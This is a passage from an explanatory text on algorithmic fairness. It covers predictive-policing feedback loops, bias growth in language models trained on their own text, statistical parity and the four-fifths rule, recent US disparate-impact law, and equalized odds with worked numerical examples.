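Some models influence the records they are later trained on. Neither of the two classifications has a separate category for this effect. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, simulated this effect for predictive policing, the use of crime records to decide where officers should patrol. They needed a measure of crime that did not come from the police, and chose drug use because a national health survey covers it. They combined the 2011 survey with a synthetic population (a computer-generated set of residents matching the city's demographics) to estimate the number of drug users in each small square of Oakland, California. The estimated rate of use was fairly even across the city, but in the police records for 2010, two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

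Lum and Isaac fed the police records into an algorithm published by PredPol, a large seller of such software. It treats crimes like earthquakes that have aftershocks. The predicted rate in a square at time t is

μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is the square's baseline, the tᵢ are the times of earlier recorded crimes, θ sets the size of the aftershock effect and ω how quickly it fades. Nothing in the formula allows for how many officers were looking.

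Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and noted which squares it flagged. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across these groups. So far, the algorithm had only repeated the pattern in the records. To simulate feedback, they assumed that police would record 20% more crimes in any flagged square, and added the extra crimes to the data for the following days. The algorithm's predictions then increasingly concentrated crime in the flagged squares.

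### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains feedback loops using an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts, north and south. The urn holds white balls for crimes recorded in the north and black balls for crimes recorded in the south. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The mix of balls serves as the estimate of where crime happens, and it also determines how likely the officer is to patrol each district.

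If the two crime rates are equal, the urn can settle on any split of patrols, not only an even one, because an unvisited district adds no records. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely. If a visit finds a crime with probability 10% in the north and 11% in the south, the correct share of patrols for the south is 11/21, or 52.4%. The table shows how the urn's split differs from that share.

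| South's share of the balls in the urn | South's expected share of new balls |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 90.8% |

When the urn is evenly split, new balls arrive in the correct proportion. But they increase the south's share of the urn, and therefore its share of patrols and of the next new balls. The south's share of new balls is always higher than its current share of the urn, so its share of the urn can't settle below 100%. Ensign and colleagues proved that it converges to 100% with probability 1.

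The proof concerns the very long run. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour and chance is ignored, the south's share reaches 90% only after the officer has recorded more than a trillion crimes. With rates this close, early luck matters more than the difference between them. Convergence is faster when the rates differ more and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland districts with the most recorded drug incidents, which had estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 a day, and gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The busier district should have received 56.7% of patrols, but over 1,000 days the simulations converged on sending every patrol there.

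Their correction discards some of the discoveries. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and records the crime only if that ball has the other district's colour. If 90% of the balls are black, the officer goes south nine days in ten but records only a tenth of the crimes found there. In general, if the south's share of the urn is s, the chance of adding a black ball is s × 0.11 × (1 − s), and the chance of adding a white one is (1 − s) × 0.10 × s. Both chances include the factor s(1 − s), so new balls arrive in the ratio 11 to 10 whatever the urn contains. Because the method only filters the input, a police department could apply it without changing the vendor's software. In simulations of PredPol's algorithm, it brought patrols close to the correct shares, but with a lot of noise.

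Crimes that residents report greatly weaken the loop if the reports come from both districts regardless of where the officer went. If these reports track the true rates and make up half the data, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the south 53.6% of patrols instead of 52.4%. The busier of the two Oakland districts gets 60% instead of 57%. In their simulations, PredPol's own algorithm seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports.

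Crime reports may also depend on policing. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites a finding by Levitt that a 10% increase in officers per head was associated with a 1.5% rise in the reporting rate for household thefts. He also cites an estimate by Desmond and colleagues that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers there beat a man. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction might fail if discoveries and reports don't follow the true crime rate.

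### Objections and field evidence

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, objected that most such systems predict burglaries and other crimes that victims report, not drug arrests. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where Lum and Isaac worked, replied in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data included incidents without an arrest, and that crime reports also vary with police attention and with residents' willingness to call. Some critics said that people do not always use drugs where they live. HRDAG answered that about 65% of the incidents involved possession, and that the feedback result does not depend on where users live. This is true, but the result does depend on the extra 20% of recorded crimes, which Lum and Isaac assumed and did not measure.

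Brantingham and colleagues used data from a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol, each 500 feet square. The boxes were chosen by either PredPol's method or a human analyst, assigned at random, and the officers did not know which. The ethnic mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but so did crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower on algorithm days in the third (8.5% against 14.9%).

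This trial provides the best direct evidence on arrests, and it counts against the claim that the software made them more biased than existing practice. But the analysts' choices could also have been biased, and the trial did not measure stops or searches. It was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop that builds up over months, because algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random in the same divisions and added to the same crime records. Two of the three researchers had helped develop the method.

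The news organization The Markup (2021) obtained 5.9 million actual PredPol predictions for 38 American cities and counties. In 20 of them, most white residents lived in areas that the software targeted less than the median or not at all. The same was true of black residents in four places and Latino residents in seven. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime that day. Runaway feedback occurs only if predictions change what the police record, and these figures show no sign of that. Hardly any department released data on how its officers responded to the predictions, so unequal targeting is much better documented than runaway feedback.

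### Language models trained on their own text

A similar loop can form when developers train language models on text that other models wrote. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that models over-represent the most common patterns in their training data when they generate text, so rarer perspectives drop out and a model trained on that text can acquire an exaggerated version of the first model's biases.

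Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested this on a small model with half a billion parameters. They trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, then for five rounds on biographies generated by its previous version. To measure bias, they had it choose a person's occupation from two options and calculated a score from the squared differences between men's and women's true positive rates. When the model generated biographies by continuing the openings of real ones, the score rose from 13.2 at the start to 15.8 after one round and 19.4 after five. Performance on a general knowledge test had barely changed after the first round, which supports their conclusion that bias can grow before other damage is obvious.

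When the model wrote new biographies from a few examples, the score rose to 18.8 after two rounds but fell back to 13.5 after five. By then the model did no better than chance on the knowledge test, so the score may have fallen because its errors had become more evenly spread. Training a half-billion-parameter model only on its own output is also an extreme case. The effect should be weaker when developers mix in human text.

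### New settings and misread scores

The same model can work well in one place and fail in another. Danks and London give the example of a health-care system moved from a research hospital to a rural clinic, where the patients differ and the system may assume resources that the clinic doesn't have. They distinguish this transfer problem from training data bias by where the developers intended the system to be used. If a self-driving car is trained only in Pittsburgh but meant for the whole United States, the bias comes from its training data. Shipping the car to Britain, where people drive on the left, would create a transfer problem.

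A change in the base rate alone can make a model's positive predictions less reliable. For the women in the parole example, half of whom failed, the model had a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%, and 60% of its predictions of failure were correct. Suppose a board elsewhere adopts the model with the same two rates, but only 200 of its 1,000 parolees fail. The model flags 120 of them, plus 320 of the 800 who succeed, so only 27% of its predictions of failure are correct. If the board assumed the figure was still 60%, it would detain many people on much weaker evidence than it thought it had.

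People can also misread a score even in the setting it was designed for. Danks and London imagine a monitoring system that gives each person a "surveillance value". The value might mean how likely the person is to be doing something suspicious, how similar they are to past offenders, or merely how uncertain their identity is. Anyone who acts on the number needs to know which meaning is intended, but developers can rarely spell out what an output means in every context. Users of predictive policing software can make the same kind of mistake if they read a map of where police will record crime as a map of where crime will happen. Lum and Isaac warn that such software also shifts responsibility for patrols from commanders, who could once be asked to justify them, to a program that few people understand.

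## Ignoring the protected attribute, and equal selection rates

Under the simplest definition, a model is fair if it does not use the protected attribute A. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness, or blindness, and Gajane calls it parity of treatment. The prediction Ŷ depends only on the features X, which do not include A, so two people with the same features get the same prediction whatever their group. An institution can meet this definition without collecting sensitive data, and an auditor can check it by reading the list of inputs. The definition also excludes the most obvious kind of disparate treatment, a rule that explicitly uses race or sex.

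Even when a model ignores the protected attribute, other features can act as proxies for it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call unawareness ineffective for this reason. Gajane cites studies that inferred people's age, religion and sexual orientation from their Facebook data.

### How a blind rule can discriminate

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware Data Mining*, gave an early method for finding such cases. They searched records for rules of the form "if these conditions hold, deny credit". If a rule mentioned a protected group, they divided the denial rate under the rule by the denial rate for everyone in the same setting, and called the rule discriminatory when this ratio exceeded a chosen limit. Testing a rule that mentioned no protected group required outside information, such as census data.

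Suppose a lender does not record applicants' race, and it refuses 25% of applicants across a city but 90% of those from one neighbourhood, where 80% of applicants are black. Of every 100 applicants from that neighbourhood, the lender refuses 90, and at most 20 of those can be people who are not black. It therefore refuses at least 70 of the 80 black applicants, or 87.5%, which is 3.5 times the city-wide rate, even though the neighbourhood rule does not use race.

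Deleting A can also distort how a model uses the features that remain. Žliobaitė and Custers (2016) demonstrated this with linear regression in *Using sensitive personal data may be necessary for avoiding discrimination*. An invented example shows the mechanism. Suppose a firm has always set pay, in thousands of dollars, by the formula

pay = 20 + 2 × (years of further education) − 6 × A,

where A = 1 for minority employees. The two groups are equally large. Half the majority have eight years of further education and half have four, while half the minority have four years and half have none. An analyst deletes A and fits a straight line to the rest. The best-fitting line is 14 + 2.75 × years.

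| Employee | Past pay | Blind model | Model fitted with A, then A set to its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 8 years | 36 | 36 | 33 |
| Majority, 4 years | 28 | 25 | 25 |
| Minority, 4 years | 22 | 25 | 25 |
| Minority, none | 14 | 14 | 17 |

Under the blind model, each year of education adds $2,750 to pay, although the firm itself valued a year at $2,000. Minority employees have less education on average, so having few years of education partly signals membership of the minority, and the fitted line attributes part of the old penalty to education. Comparing the two employees with four years of education would reveal no problem. But the average gap between the groups was originally $14,000, of which education explained $8,000 and the penalty the other $6,000. Under the blind model the gap is still $11,000, so half the penalty remains.

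The last column shows a remedy similar to that of Žliobaitė and Custers. The analyst keeps A while fitting, which recovers the true value of a year of education, and then gives everybody the same value of A when setting pay. The final formula, 17 + 2 × years, ignores group membership, but the analyst could not have found it without knowing each employee's group. The remedy also assumes that the $6,000 was due to prejudice, but the numbers would be the same if it reflected a real difference in the work that the file did not record.

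Ignoring the protected attribute does a different kind of harm when a feature means different things in different groups. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) imagines a minority whose most talented students go into science and engineering while its weaker students go into finance, with the pattern reversed in the majority. An organization that looks for talent by selecting economists will pick the majority's best students but the minority's weaker ones, because it ignores group membership.

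### When blindness helps

The usual example in favour of blindness is the orchestral audition. In *Orchestrating Impartiality*, Goldin and Rouse (2000) compared auditions with and without a screen hiding the player from the jury. They estimated that the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50%. Gajane cites the study as evidence that blindness can work. Critics, including the statistician Andrew Gelman in 2019, have since questioned it because the estimates are very imprecise and those for the semi-final round suggest that the screen lowered women's chances.

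Even if the estimate is right, it does not transfer easily to machine learning. A jury behind a screen hears almost nothing but the playing, so the screen removes the proxies along with the attribute, whereas deleting a column from a lender's file leaves the proxies in place. Blindness is also a more plausible remedy when the person judging is prejudiced than when the prejudice is already in the records.

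Gajane reports a less favourable result from Fryer and colleagues, who studied a hypothetical cut in admissions at seven colleges, made without changing the racial mix of their students. They found that race-blind selection was as efficient as race-conscious selection in the short run, but less efficient in the long run.

### Equal selection rates

Statistical parity looks at the results of a model and disregards its inputs. It requires each group to receive positive decisions at the same rate:

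P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

Equivalently, the decision gives no information about a person's group. If a bank satisfies parity and 30% of its applicants are black, then 30% of the people it approves and 30% of those it refuses are black. Proxies no longer matter for this purpose, because the definition constrains the outcome however the model arrived at it.

Exact equality is rare, so researchers allow some difference between the two rates. Dwork and colleagues accept a difference of up to a chosen amount ε, while others use the ratio of the rates. The two measures can rank the same disparities differently. Approval rates of 95% and 76% differ by 19 points and have a ratio of 0.8, while rates of 5% and 3% differ by only two points but have a ratio of 0.6, which is further from equality.

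In the parole tables, the gap of 3.3 percentage points between the men's and women's predicted failure rates satisfies parity if ε is 0.05 but violates it if ε is 0.02. To close the gap completely, the board could release 50 more of the men it now plans to hold. If it picked them at random, about 38 of the 50 would fail, since predictions of failure for men are right 75% of the time. Or it could hold 33 more women, of whom about 20 would have stayed out of trouble. Either change would achieve parity, though the harm would fall on possible victims in the first case and on prisoners in the second.

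A gap may also have an acceptable explanation, such as the haulage firm's need for licensed drivers. Conditional statistical parity allows for this. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, define it as equal rates among people who share the same values of certain legitimate factors, L:

P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, A = 1) for every value l.

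Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 women on parole and 1,000 of the 1,500 men have an earlier conviction for violence, and that the model predicts failure for 70% of the people with such a conviction and 20% of those without, regardless of sex. It then predicts failure for 420 + 80 = 500 women and 700 + 100 = 800 men, which are the totals in the tables. The model slightly violates statistical parity but satisfies the conditional version.

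The result then depends on which factors count as legitimate. If L is empty, the definition is ordinary statistical parity. If L contains every feature, any blind model with a fixed rule passes automatically, because it gives identical decisions to people with identical features. An institution that wants to pass can therefore keep adding factors, including ones that result from discrimination. Leaving out a relevant factor can be just as misleading, as it was in the Berkeley admissions figures.

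### The four-fifths rule

Under the four-fifths rule, an employer's selection procedure shows "adverse impact" if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. A committee advising California's fair employment commission drew up the test in 1971, and federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If a firm hires 50% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the ratio is 0.6, and the firm would have to justify its procedure.

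The rule uses the rate of favourable decisions, which for parole is the release rate. The ratio of release rates is 0.93, which would pass. With the "tuned" version of the men's table, the board would release only a third of the men, and the ratio would drop to 0.67, which would fail.

As Hardt and colleagues note, computer scientists have turned this rule into a formal definition of "disparate impact". In law it is only a rule of thumb for one step of an argument. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal law on employment discrimination, a plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary to the business. Even if that defense succeeds, the plaintiff can win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer as well with less disparity. A ratio of 0.6 can therefore be lawful,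 and under the guidelines agencies can still act on a ratio of 0.85 if the difference is statistically and practically significant. When the numbers are small, a single hire can also change the ratio substantially. If a firm hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, and hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8.

An employer that adjusts its decisions to reach a target ratio of selection rates also takes a legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a city refused to use test results to promote white firefighters because black and Hispanic candidates had scored much lower and it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment. Anyone who corrects a model by using the protected attribute A at decision time must consider that ruling.

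### Disparate impact law since 2025

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). The White House argued in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) that disparate-impact liability violates equal treatment because it forces institutions to rebalance outcomes along racial lines. The order directed agencies to give such cases low priority, according to *Trump's Executive Order*, a critical account by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. In December 2025 the Justice Department issued a rule to remove disparate-impact liability from its regulations. The Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases in August 2026, as Law360 reported in *FTC Abandons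 Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official standing. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they press employers to discriminate by race. In its view, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose. The opinion covers the Uniform Guidelines but lacks the force of law, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The commission then announced a plan to rescind the guidelines, and the final rule is projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported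 that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

None of this repeals Title VII. According to the National Law Review, private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue, and an employer can still defend a practice as a business necessity. But without the guidelines, the employer would lose the accepted method of proving that defence. In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, wrote in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws that Congress passed, and that unjustified disparate impact remains unlawful.

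In the most closely watched private case, Derek Mobley, who said he had unsuccessfully applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform, sued Workday itself, alleging that its screening tools disadvantage applicants by race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal court in California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 it gave preliminary permission for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate. Employers are unsure whether to keep testing their own tools for disparate impact, as Bloomberg Government reported in *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

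### The case for parity

The best argument for statistical parity as a technical definition is that it does not use the recorded outcome Y. Gajane considers it particularly useful when the labels come from past human decisions. For example, a fairness test that compares predictions with a prejudiced manager's ratings builds in the manager's prejudice, which comparing selection rates avoids.

Statistical parity can also block a kind of exclusion that looks neutral. Dwork and colleagues imagine a lender that shows a worse advertisement to people with low credit scores. In a population of 1,000, 90 of the 100 minority members and 90 of the 900 majority members have low scores. A lender hostile to the minority could replace the worse advertisement with an insulting one, driving away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority. This would treat everyone with the same score alike, but it would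 violate statistical parity because the two groups would see the insulting advertisement at different rates.

Critics commonly object that parity ignores merit and makes institutions less efficient. Gajane answers with evidence on affirmative action, mostly from India, where he considers the policy equivalent to statistical parity. Bagde and colleagues found that it had little effect on whether students graduated on time, and that its beneficiaries' test scores improved after the first year. Deshpande and Weisskopf found no sign that it had made the Indian Railways less efficient. For the United States, Gajane quotes a survey in which Holzer and Neumark called the efficiency case against affirmative action "weak at best". These studies are evidence against large efficiency losses, but they don't show that parity has no cost in a setting such as lending, where each mistaken approval directly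 loses the lender money. On merit, Gajane replies that test scores partly reflect social advantage, and that selection without affirmative action was often already discriminatory.

### What parity permits and what it forbids

Parity constrains how many people a model selects from each group, but not which people. Dwork and colleagues show how an employer could abuse this by hiring the best tenth of one group and a random tenth of the other. If 90% of the first set and 50% of the second do well, the employer can later cite these results as a reason to hire fewer people from the second group. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, and report that something similar apparently happens when firms interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take less care to invite the best ones. Hardt and colleagues add that this can happen without malice, because a model with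 little training data about a group will choose almost at random within it.

Equal selection rates between groups also don't guarantee fair treatment within them. An advertiser could show a product to equal shares of two groups, but choose people likely to want it from one group and people unlikely to want it from the other. Galanter's assessment of Indian affirmative action, which Gajane summarizes, found a similar problem in practice, with large gains spread unevenly among the protected groups.

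Dwork and colleagues propose a form of affirmative action that keeps parity but restricts how individuals are chosen. Their method matches each member of the minority with similar members of the majority, spreading the matches evenly over the majority. It then chooses decisions for the majority, taking the matched minority members into account, and gives each minority member the same chances as their matches. When qualifications fall on a single scale, this roughly matches people by rank within their own group, so the strongest tenth of one group gets the same chances as the strongest tenth of the other. This makes the self-fulfilling prophecy much harder to engineer, but the method still treats some equally qualified people from different groups differently.

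Hardt and colleagues point out that if base rates differ between groups, even a perfect predictor violates statistical parity. Better selection within groups cannot solve this problem. In the parole example, a model that never erred would predict failure for 500 of the 1,000 women and 1,000 of the 1,500 men, or 50% and 67%. To equalize the rates, the board would have to release 250 men who will be arrested again, hold 167 women who won't, or do some of each. The perfect model would also fail the four-fifths test, since the ratio of men's to women's release rates would be 0.67.

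The actual model passes that test largely because it predicts poorly. When a model has the same true and false positive rates in both groups, the gap in how often it flags each group equals the gap in base rates multiplied by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Here that is 16.7 points × (0.6 − 0.4), or 3.3 points. A model that flagged people by tossing a coin would have equal true and false positive rates, so it would satisfy parity exactly. An institution that measures only selection rates can therefore judge a model to be fair when it is merely inaccurate.

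Defenders of parity can reply that a perfect predictor of Y reproduces any errors in Y. If unequal policing has distorted the arrest records, parity might come closer to the right answer than a perfect forecast of arrests. They can also accept the records as accurate but object to the base rates as the result of earlier injustice that a lender or employer should help to undo. Neither reply works where the outcome is well measured and the decision maker has no such duty. The disagreement is mostly about whether those two conditions hold, which cannot be determined from selection rates.

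### Preferences in place of equality

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, proposed relaxing parity by asking what each group would choose. They measure a group's benefit as the share of its members who receive the favourable decision and allow a separate rule for each group. Suppose a bank could satisfy statistical parity by approving 40% of each group, but uses these rules instead.

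| | Approved under group 1's rule | Approved under group 2's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60% | 50% |
| Group 2 | 35% | 45% |

Group 1's selection rate is 60% and group 2's is 45%, so parity fails. But neither group would have a higher rate under the other's rule, a condition Zafar and colleagues call preferred treatment. This condition adapts the economists' idea of an envy-free division, in which nobody would swap their share for anyone else's. Both rates are also higher than the 40% each group would get under parity, which satisfies a second condition, preferred impact.

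The most accurate rule under these conditions is always at least as accurate as the best rule under the parity conditions they relax, because any rule that meets a parity condition also meets its relaxed version. When a single rule applies to everyone, neither group can prefer the other's rule, and a rule that satisfies statistical parity leaves each group exactly as well off as under parity. In experiments on synthetic and real data, Zafar and colleagues found that the relaxed conditions did allow more accurate decisions.

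One drawback is that large gaps can remain. Another is that what a group prefers on average may not be what each member prefers. Some people in group 2 whom the bank refuses might have been approved under group 1's rule. The measure of benefit also counts every approval as a gain, even a loan that the borrower cannot repay. Finally, a bank that applies a different rule to each group has to use A for every decision, which fairness through unawareness forbids and American law may treat as disparate treatment.

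## Equal error rates

Statistical parity compares everyone in one group with everyone in another, whatever they went on to do. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed comparing only people with the same outcome, such as borrowers who repay in one group with borrowers who repay in the other. Under their main definition, equalized odds, the prediction Ŷ and the protected attribute A are independent conditional on the outcome Y. For two groups and a yes-or-no prediction, this means

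P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1.

When y = 1, the two sides are the groups' true positive rates, and when y = 0 they are the false positive rates. For example, a bank satisfies equalized odds if, in each group, it approves 80% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who would default.

Hardt and colleagues call the weaker version equal opportunity. It keeps only the condition for y = 1, assuming that Y = 1 is the better outcome, such as repayment. Borrowers who would repay then have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, but the bank may approve future defaulters at different rates. In the parole example, Y = 1 is a rearrest, so the condition must apply to Y = 0 instead. Berk and colleagues note that equal opportunity then concerns people who would not reoffend and requires equal false positive rates.

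The parole tables satisfy equalized odds exactly because both error rates are 40% for women and for men, even though the base rates differ. But equal error rates can still be high. For example, deciding by coin toss or detaining everybody also satisfies equalized odds.

### Other names, and two similar definitions

Several papers proposed this criterion at about the same time under different names. Berk and colleagues call it "conditional procedure accuracy equality", and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls it "error rate balance". Zafar and colleagues call a violation of it "disparate mistreatment", although *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) uses that term for the criterion itself. Later authors often call the criterion "separation".

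Overall accuracy equality instead requires the same share of correct predictions in each group. Suppose the model flagged 800 of the 1,000 men who fail but cleared only 100 of the 500 who succeed. It would be right about 900 of the 1,500 men, or 60%, the same as for the women. But it would wrongly flag 80% of the men who succeed, compared with 40% of the women who succeed.

Berk and colleagues' treatment equality requires the same number of false negatives for each false positive. In any group,

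FN / FP = (false negative rate / false positive rate) × (number who fail / number who succeed).

If two groups have the same error rates, the ratio of false negatives to false positives still varies with the base rate, as in the parole tables. Equalized odds and treatment equality therefore conflict whenever base rates differ, unless the model never makes one of the two kinds of error. The "tuned" table for the men satisfies treatment equality, but only because the false negative rates are unequal. Hellman (2020, *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*) treats a difference in this ratio between groups as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself.

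### The argument for equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues' case for the criterion has three premises.

1. A test of fairness should not condemn a model that makes no mistakes. Such a model has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in every group, so it satisfies equalized odds whatever the base rates.
2. Predictions may differ between groups only as far as the actual outcomes do. A model may flag more men than women if more men fail, but it may not use a man's sex as a substitute for what he will do.
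3. If a model predicts poorly for some group, the cost should fall on the decision maker, who can do something about it.

The premise about perfect models rules out statistical parity, but equalized odds is not the only criterion consistent with it. All of a perfect model's predictions of failure and success are correct, so it also satisfies the criteria based on the columns of the confusion table.

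The moral case for equal error rates therefore depends mostly on comparing people with the same outcome. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2019) support this comparison in *Fair Equality of Chances for Prediction-based Decisions*, arguing that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects, whatever their morally arbitrary traits. If repayment is what justifies a loan, this principle implies equalized odds.

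*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reaches the criterion from people's welfare. Suppose a loan is worth w₁ to someone who would repay it, and a refusal is worth w₀. The average benefit to such people in a group is

(true positive rate × w₁) + ((1 − true positive rate) × w₀).

If w₁ and w₀ differ from each other but are the same in both groups, the average benefits are equal only when the true positive rates are equal. The same reasoning applied to people who would default gives equal false positive rates. The derivation fails if a refusal does more harm in one group, perhaps because its members have no other lender.

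The premise about costs is a claim about incentives. Suppose a bank approves 90% of reliable and 10% of unreliable applicants from the majority, but 70% and 30% from the minority, because it knows less about them. Until it has better data on the minority, it could comply by approving majority applicants at the minority's rates. For every 1,000 majority applicants, half of them reliable, it would then make 100 fewer good loans and 100 more bad ones. Better data on the minority would avoid that loss, so the bank has a reason to pay for it. In the meantime, though, the 100 reliable majority applicants who are refused loans are harmed too, and no one in the minority gains a loan as a result.

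### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Any label bias in Y carries over to equalized odds. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 parolees, of whom 500 reoffend. A model flags 60% of the reoffenders and 40% of the others in both groups, so it treats people who behave alike the same way. The police arrest every reoffender in the first group but only a random half of those in the second.

An auditor who has only the arrest records will count the second group's 250 unarrested offenders as people who did not offend. The model flagged 150 of them, along with 200 of the 500 people who in fact did not offend. The second group's false positive rate therefore appears to be 350 out of 750, or 47%, compared with 40% for the first. A board that corrected this gap would be more lenient towards the group that the police already favoured.

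Defenders can reply that every criterion that uses Y has this problem, as does any measure of accuracy. Statistical parity avoids it only because it ignores the outcome. A more practical response is to choose an outcome less affected by the bias. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, suggest predicting arrests for violent offences instead of minor ones, because researchers believe unequal policing distorts arrests for violent offences less.

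### One threshold, different error rates

Even with perfect records, error rates can differ between groups when an institution holds everyone to the same standard. Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) illustrate it with police searches in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers can easily tell which. They search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. Searches of white drivers then succeed 75% of the time and searches of black drivers 50%. Officers apply the same threshold to both groups, but the lower success rate makes it look as if they search black drivers on weaker suspicion. The success rate is an average over everyone searched, so it is a poor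 guide to how officers treat drivers at the margin, whose chance is close to 10%.

Simoiu and colleagues also developed a test that estimates the thresholds themselves. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that comparing success rates can mislead in practice.

Corbett-Davies and Goel extended the argument to error rates. In this invented example, a court has 1,000 defendants awaiting trial in each of two groups. Every defendant has either a 20% or a 60% chance of being arrested again if released. The court knows each defendant's risk and detains anyone whose risk is above 50%.

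| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Released, at 20% risk | 800 | 400 |
| Detained, at 60% risk | 200 | 600 |
| Base rate | 28% | 44% |
| False positive rate | 80 of 720 (11%) | 240 of 560 (43%) |
| False negative rate | 160 of 280 (57%) | 80 of 440 (18%) |

The court treats any two people with the same risk alike, yet the false positive rate is almost four times as high in group 2 as in group 1. To lower that rate to 11%, the court would have to release about 444 of the 600 high-risk defendants in group 2 while detaining everyone in group 1 with the same risk. About 267 of those released would be arrested again.

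Corbett-Davies and Goel used COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, and assumed that the best threshold for detention was a 25% risk of violent reoffending. The least harmful way to equalize false positive rates would then be to set the threshold at about 31% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (One sentence in the paper reverses these figures, which contradicts the paper's explanation.) The court would detain some white defendants below the 25% threshold and release some black defendants above it, whose most likely victims live in their own communities.

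The same data count against the incentive argument. Corbett-Davies and Goel measured the quality of the risk scores by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. It was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so worse information did not explain the higher false positive rate for black defendants. They could also equalize the rates by making the predictions for black defendants worse. To do this, they blurred the differences between high and low risks until the AUC fell to 0.57, barely better than chance.

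A group's false positive rate can also fall while its members become worse off. Suppose the police start arresting people in group 2 for minor drug offences, and the court releases 400 of them, none of whom pose a risk. The group's false positive rate drops from 43% to 25% (240 of 960), although the court still detains the same 600 people.

Error rates can differ between groups even when their base rates are equal. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines giving each person a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and assigning people at random to two rooms. The algorithm predicts heads whenever the label is above 0.5. Room A has 12 coins labelled 0.75 and eight labelled 0.125, and room B has ten labelled 0.6 and ten labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates, each room has ten heads. But the false positive rate is 30%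 in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rate is 10% in room A and 40% in room B. The algorithm ignores which room a person is in and no other rule predicts better, so Hedden concludes that equal error rates are not necessary for fairness.

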